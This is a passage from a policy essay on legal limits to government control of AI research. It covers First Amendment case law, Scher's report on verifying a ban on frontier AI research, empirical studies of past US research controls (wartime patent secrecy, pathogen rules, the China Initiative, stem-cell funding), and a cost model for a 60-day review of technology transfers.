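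The judges objected especially to the procedure. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, a censor must go to court quickly and carry the burden of proof, and can hold back the work only briefly in the meantime. The encryption rules had none of these safeguards. But the appeal court withdrew its ruling to rehear the case with more judges, the government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the rehearing never produced a decision. As with Fouchier's export licence, the dispute ended before a higher court had settled the law.

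An AI paper therefore has the strongest free-speech protection. Source code has somewhat less, because it can also be run. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeal court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Model weights are a harder case because nobody can read their billions of numbers as an argument, but researchers do publish them so that others can study the model.

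The government has the most freedom to halt hosted access, because switching off a service looks more like recalling a product than censoring a book. A developer could reply that a model's answers are speech and that users have a right to receive them. Courts have not settled this. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

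These cases favour the structure of Anthropic's draft over the FRONTIER Act's, at least for published code and weights. Under the draft, the government goes to court first and carries the burden of proof, much as *Freedman* requires. An emergency order from the commerce secretary against publishing weights would be easier to challenge. The secretary could reduce that risk by going to court within days.

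The First Amendment binds only governments, so a private university or a company's safety committee can refuse to publish its own work. A committee at a state university, however, is part of the government. If Sahoo and colleagues' draft regulation made such a committee block a paper, the researcher would have a good case against the committee. A refusal to license software to a weapons company would be much easier to defend.

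### What limits on research itself would need

A government can see whether a developer obeys an order to stop a release, but a ban on research is much harder to check. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how countries could check such a ban under an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher leaves open which research to ban and lists 28 ways to detect violations or make them less likely.

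The main difficulty is that researchers can develop new algorithms with very little computing power. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end AI chips, or around 10²¹ operations. That is a hundred-thousandth of the computing that would bring a developer under the FRONTIER Act. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

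Bigger experiments are easier to spot, and many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one. If inspectors monitored the largest data centres and reviewed the training code there, a secret team could still invent a new method but would have trouble using it at scale. Secret data centres would defeat this check, and Scher considers them the hardest problem.

The people who could advance the most capable AI models are easier to watch than the chips, at least for now. Scher puts their number at perhaps tens of thousands, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best means of finding hidden projects. An American programme that gives financial whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies that declare their work, Scher favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do. Inspectors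 could also work on site, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Criminal penalties would deter many people. Scher guesses that they could cut research on the most capable models to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. The estimate also assumes that people still do the research. Once AI systems can do most of it, a violator would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, instead of researchers who might refuse out of conscience or fear for their careers.

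These methods would work less well for a ban on weapons-related research. Many more people know how to build a small navigation model than a leading language model, and it needs far less computing power. The code for a delivery drone may also be identical to the code for an attack drone, so a reviewer who read every line still couldn't tell which one the team intended to build.

The stronger methods on the list include monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations, lie detectors and review of papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could use some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage work the ban was not meant to cover.

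## What earlier controls did to research

Governments have often restricted research, and some of their controls damaged unrelated work in the way Scher fears. Researchers have measured the effects of four American controls: secrecy orders on wartime patent applications, rules for handling dangerous pathogens, investigations of scientists with ties to China, and limits on stem-cell funding. Their studies measure lost research but seldom the harm prevented, so they are a better guide to how much research might be lost to a veto than to whether the veto would be worth that loss.

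Officials stopped some work directly, and the controls also had a chilling effect on people whom no official had stopped. A government can decide how many projects it refuses, but it has much less control over how many people it deters.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940, Congress let the US patent office keep an invention secret and withhold its patent if disclosure might endanger public safety or defence. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 they faced up to two years in prison for disobeying. Staff from four agencies reviewed the applications that patent examiners thought sensitive. Any one agency could impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which strongly favoured secrecy.

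The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. They covered radar and cryptography, but also synthetic rubber and other products with civilian uses. On 30 November 1945, the office lifted nearly all of them at once. An invention from 1940 might therefore have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months, regardless of their merits. Gross (2022) used this difference in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* to estimate how secrecy affected later work.

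Gross compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical field. When the original inventor had no government research contract, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. The gap appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. This suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that people did not permanently forget the ideas. Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share their work with military suppliers.

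Secrecy orders also changed what companies worked on. Gross looked at companies that had patents before the war and received at least one order during it. If the patent office had made half of a company's wartime applications in a field secret, instead of a tenth, the company was about 11 percentage points less likely to patent anything in that field from 1946 to 1950. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was largest for small companies and those without government contracts. Some companies may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks they more likely cut research, because large companies could have switched to trade secrets more easily, yet the effect on them was smaller.

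Gross measured commercial use by searching five editions of the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogue for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents never reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence comes from one company, whose rivals may have sold products that did the same job.

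The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. New terms from secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in books until 1945, when their use jumped. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a control achieved its immediate aim, although Gross did not measure whether the secrecy kept a useful weapon from Germany or Japan.

The reviewers also cleared about 19,000 applications, and Gross found no measurable delay or loss of citations among those that became patents. One probable reason for the lack of delay is that an ordinary patent took more than two years, so the reviewers could work at the same time as the examiners. By contrast, inventions from 1940 and 1941 that the office made secret took about two and a half years longer than others to become patents.

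The power continued after the war in a milder form. Since 1951, an order has lasted a year unless an agency renews it, and inventors have been able to appeal. From 2005 to 2015, the office issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

### Rules for dangerous pathogens

In 1995, a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria from an American supplier by pretending to run a laboratory. No law prevented him from having them. Congress then required laboratories to register before sending or receiving listed pathogens. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed a listed pathogen, required background checks, and set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for possession without a legitimate purpose.

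In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after these laws with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover. Research on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more institutions working together. But authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

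Joint work with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but decreased for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The decrease is surprising because the rules were mainly about keeping live, virulent bacteria secure. Some scientists may have become wary of anything to do with anthrax.

The largest change was in cost. The table shows the number of papers per million dollars of research funding, from the summary of the study in Morse (2015), *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*

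| | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 |

Dias and colleagues describe this as a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of research on the listed pathogens. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive. Relative to *Klebsiella* papers, the cost per paper rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and about 1.5-fold for Ebola.

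Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse, who co-chaired the committee that drafted the framework for the original rules, points out that the study did not account for changes in the type of research or for the high cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. Funding also surged after the anthrax letters, and some of the new money may have gone to long projects that had not yet produced many papers.

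Interviews give a better idea of what the rules themselves did. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who worked on the study with Dias, told Grant that some scientists took twice as long to do their work because of the paperwork. They had to report the exact volume of a sample even when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory. They also spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, said that clearance to enter a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998 but later took six to nine months. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, though other countries' laws and the Army's own rules added to such delays.

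In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens. Many still worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

There is little evidence on whether the rules prevented an attack. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories reported no thefts, and the only confirmed loss was one sample among 3,412 shipments. Without similar records from before the rules, nobody can tell whether the rules made theft less common. The anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, so the sender may have had authorised access.

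### Scientists with ties to China

In 2018, the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Xie, Lin and colleagues report in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) that it mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin for matters such as failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. The initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen, including Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT. After police arrested Chen in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

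NIH began its own inquiries in 2018, asking universities about scientists who had failed to disclose foreign support. By July 2021, these inquiries were known to involve 214 scientists, about 90% of them because of links to China.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) looked for effects on a much larger group. It compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. The study followed both groups from 2015 to 2021 and allowed for differences in earlier output.

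After 2018, scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group's record. Citations to their papers fell by about 10%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was no worse at universities with publicly known investigations than elsewhere.

Even if all 214 scientists were in the group with Chinese co-authors, they would make up only 0.6% of it. Most of the decline must therefore have come from people with no known accusations against them. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, some of whom had avoided new projects in China although NIH had not investigated them. They feared that any mistake in their reports would attract scrutiny, and they had to keep asking their universities about changing rules. Some had relied on Chinese laboratories and equipment, or had used joint projects to recruit students.

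The study cannot fully separate the effects of the investigations from those of the pandemic or other tensions between the two countries. Jia and colleagues also cannot tell whether the papers became less useful or other scientists became less willing to cite them.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% were worried about working with colleagues in China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

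Of the people who wanted to avoid grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for errors in forms and disclosures, and 66% worried that having Chinese collaborators would bring them under suspicion. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to want to avoid grants, which is the closest these studies come to measuring the effect on AI research.

The survey probably overstates the fear, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents volunteered, and the survey was for a group that Chinese-American scholars had founded in response to Chen's case. Anti-Asian violence also made many respondents feel unsafe, and people who think about leaving often stay.

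Publication records show that some did leave. By 2018, the number of scientists returning to China each year was already three to five times its 2005–10 level, and by 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields. This trend has no comparison group, and China was also attracting scientists with money and prestige. Those who left were a small fraction of all Chinese-American scientists, but they included Song-Chun Zhu, who had directed a computer vision centre at UCLA and later led Peking University's AI institute.

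The government has published little evidence of what the campaign prevented. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that the campaign had found very little evidence of anyone passing trade secrets to China (Thorp (2022), *The China Initiative must end*). It may still have deterred espionage that would never have been detected. NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

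### A recovery in stem-cell research

American stem-cell research lost ground after a funding restriction and then largely recovered. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only for existing cell lines. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) examined the 2001 US restriction on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. It counted later papers that cited 16 important early studies of these cells, and compared American output with foreign output. It also compared both with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, which had begun to grow rapidly in 1998, as stem cell research had, but was not subject to the restriction.

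The number of American papers building on the early stem-cell studies was about 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. Output had already fallen in 2001, before the August decision could have affected many publications. Uncertainty about what the new president would do was probably part of the reason.

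Scientists at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists kept this work physically separate from federally funded research, and several ran two laboratories. Papers with foreign co-authors dropped in 2001 but held up after that, which suggests some Americans found partners in countries with looser rules.

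The estimated damage depends on the comparison used. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem-cell research with other stem-cell research, they found a clear American decline only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because scientists could easily move between the two fields.

The recovery was good news for the scientists. But if the government had been trying to stop a dangerous technology, the same recovery would have meant the control had failed, because rich universities and foreign laboratories had found ways to continue the work.

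### Costs that a veto over transfers would share

A narrow veto over transfers would lead to some of these costs and largely avoid others.

| Cause of lost research | Where it appeared | Under a veto limited to transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Secret patents, pathogen laboratories | Yes, though usually for weeks instead of years |
| Paperwork | Pathogen laboratories | Some, mostly for the office that handles licences |
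| Criminal risk | Pathogen rules, China investigations | Not if the penalty is a lost grant or licence, but yes under export law |
| Vague scope | China investigations | Depends on how clearly the rules define a forbidden transfer |
| Loss of foreign colleagues | Anthrax research, China investigations | Little if publication and joint research stay free |

Vague scope deserves the most attention because it affects people who have done nothing wrong. According to *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026), many scientists complained that the government had defined illegitimate exchange with China too broadly. The stem-cell rule was much easier to follow because it depended on whether a cell line existed in August 2001. A university with enough money could build a second laboratory and be confident that it was obeying the rule.

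The loosely worded trigger in Sahoo and colleagues' sample rules would recreate some of this uncertainty. A published list of forbidden buyers and uses would be safer, as would a quick way to ask in advance whether a licence needs review. The committee should also let people correct honest mistakes without penalty, since fear of making them was the most common reason Chinese-American scientists gave for avoiding grants.

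If sending a trained model to a partner in Shanghai or Toronto counts as a transfer, an American university might still decide the partnership is not worth the trouble, even though both sides could publish freely.

### The price of a 60-day review

The wartime patents give some support to Sahoo and colleagues' view that a review of 30 to 60 days would do little harm, since applications that reviewers cleared did not suffer measurably. But besides causing delays, a committee will stop some harmless transfers by mistake.

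Suppose a university proposes 100 transfers a year, two of which would lead to serious harm. A committee stops 80% of the harmful transfers but also 5% of the harmless ones. Each technology is useful for three years before something better replaces it, so a 60-day delay loses about 5.5% of its value. All these figures are assumptions. The table measures losses in units of one harmless transfer's full value, so two transfers that each lose half their value count as one.

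| Review | Lost to delay | Lost to false stops | Total lost, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every transfer, 30 days | 2.6 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Every transfer, 60 days | 5.1 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| Every transfer three times, 60 days each | 13.8 | 14.0 | 27.8 |
| Only 12 suspicious transfers, 60 days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the committee reviewed every transfer, false stops would cause about as much loss as a 60-day delay and nearly twice as much as a 30-day one. The third row shows what could happen if a project had to pass separate reviews for its grant, licence and deployment, and the errors at each stage were independent.

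The best way to reduce the loss is to review fewer transfers. The last row assumes that the university's licensing office sends only 12 of the 100 to the committee, including both harmful ones. This cuts the loss from ten transfers to one, but it works only if the office doesn't overlook the dangerous cases. Judging by the surviving records, reviewers in the wartime patent system examined a similar share, roughly one application in eight.

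A cautious committee would make more mistakes than this. The wartime reviewers imposed secrecy on about 31% of the applications they examined. A committee that stopped the same share of 12 transfers would stop about four, and at least two of those would be harmless.

In the second row, the committee prevents 1.6 harmful transfers a year on average and loses the value of ten harmless ones. It is therefore worth having only if a harmful transfer does more than about six times as much damage as a harmless one does good. A licence could easily meet that test if it gave a weapons maker an important capability it could not get elsewhere, but might not if it made an existing surveillance product slightly better.

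These figures don't include the chilling effect. If fear led researchers to abandon 5% of harmless transfers before anyone reviewed them, the university would lose almost five more harmless transfers a year. That is about as many as a committee reviewing every transfer would stop by mistake.
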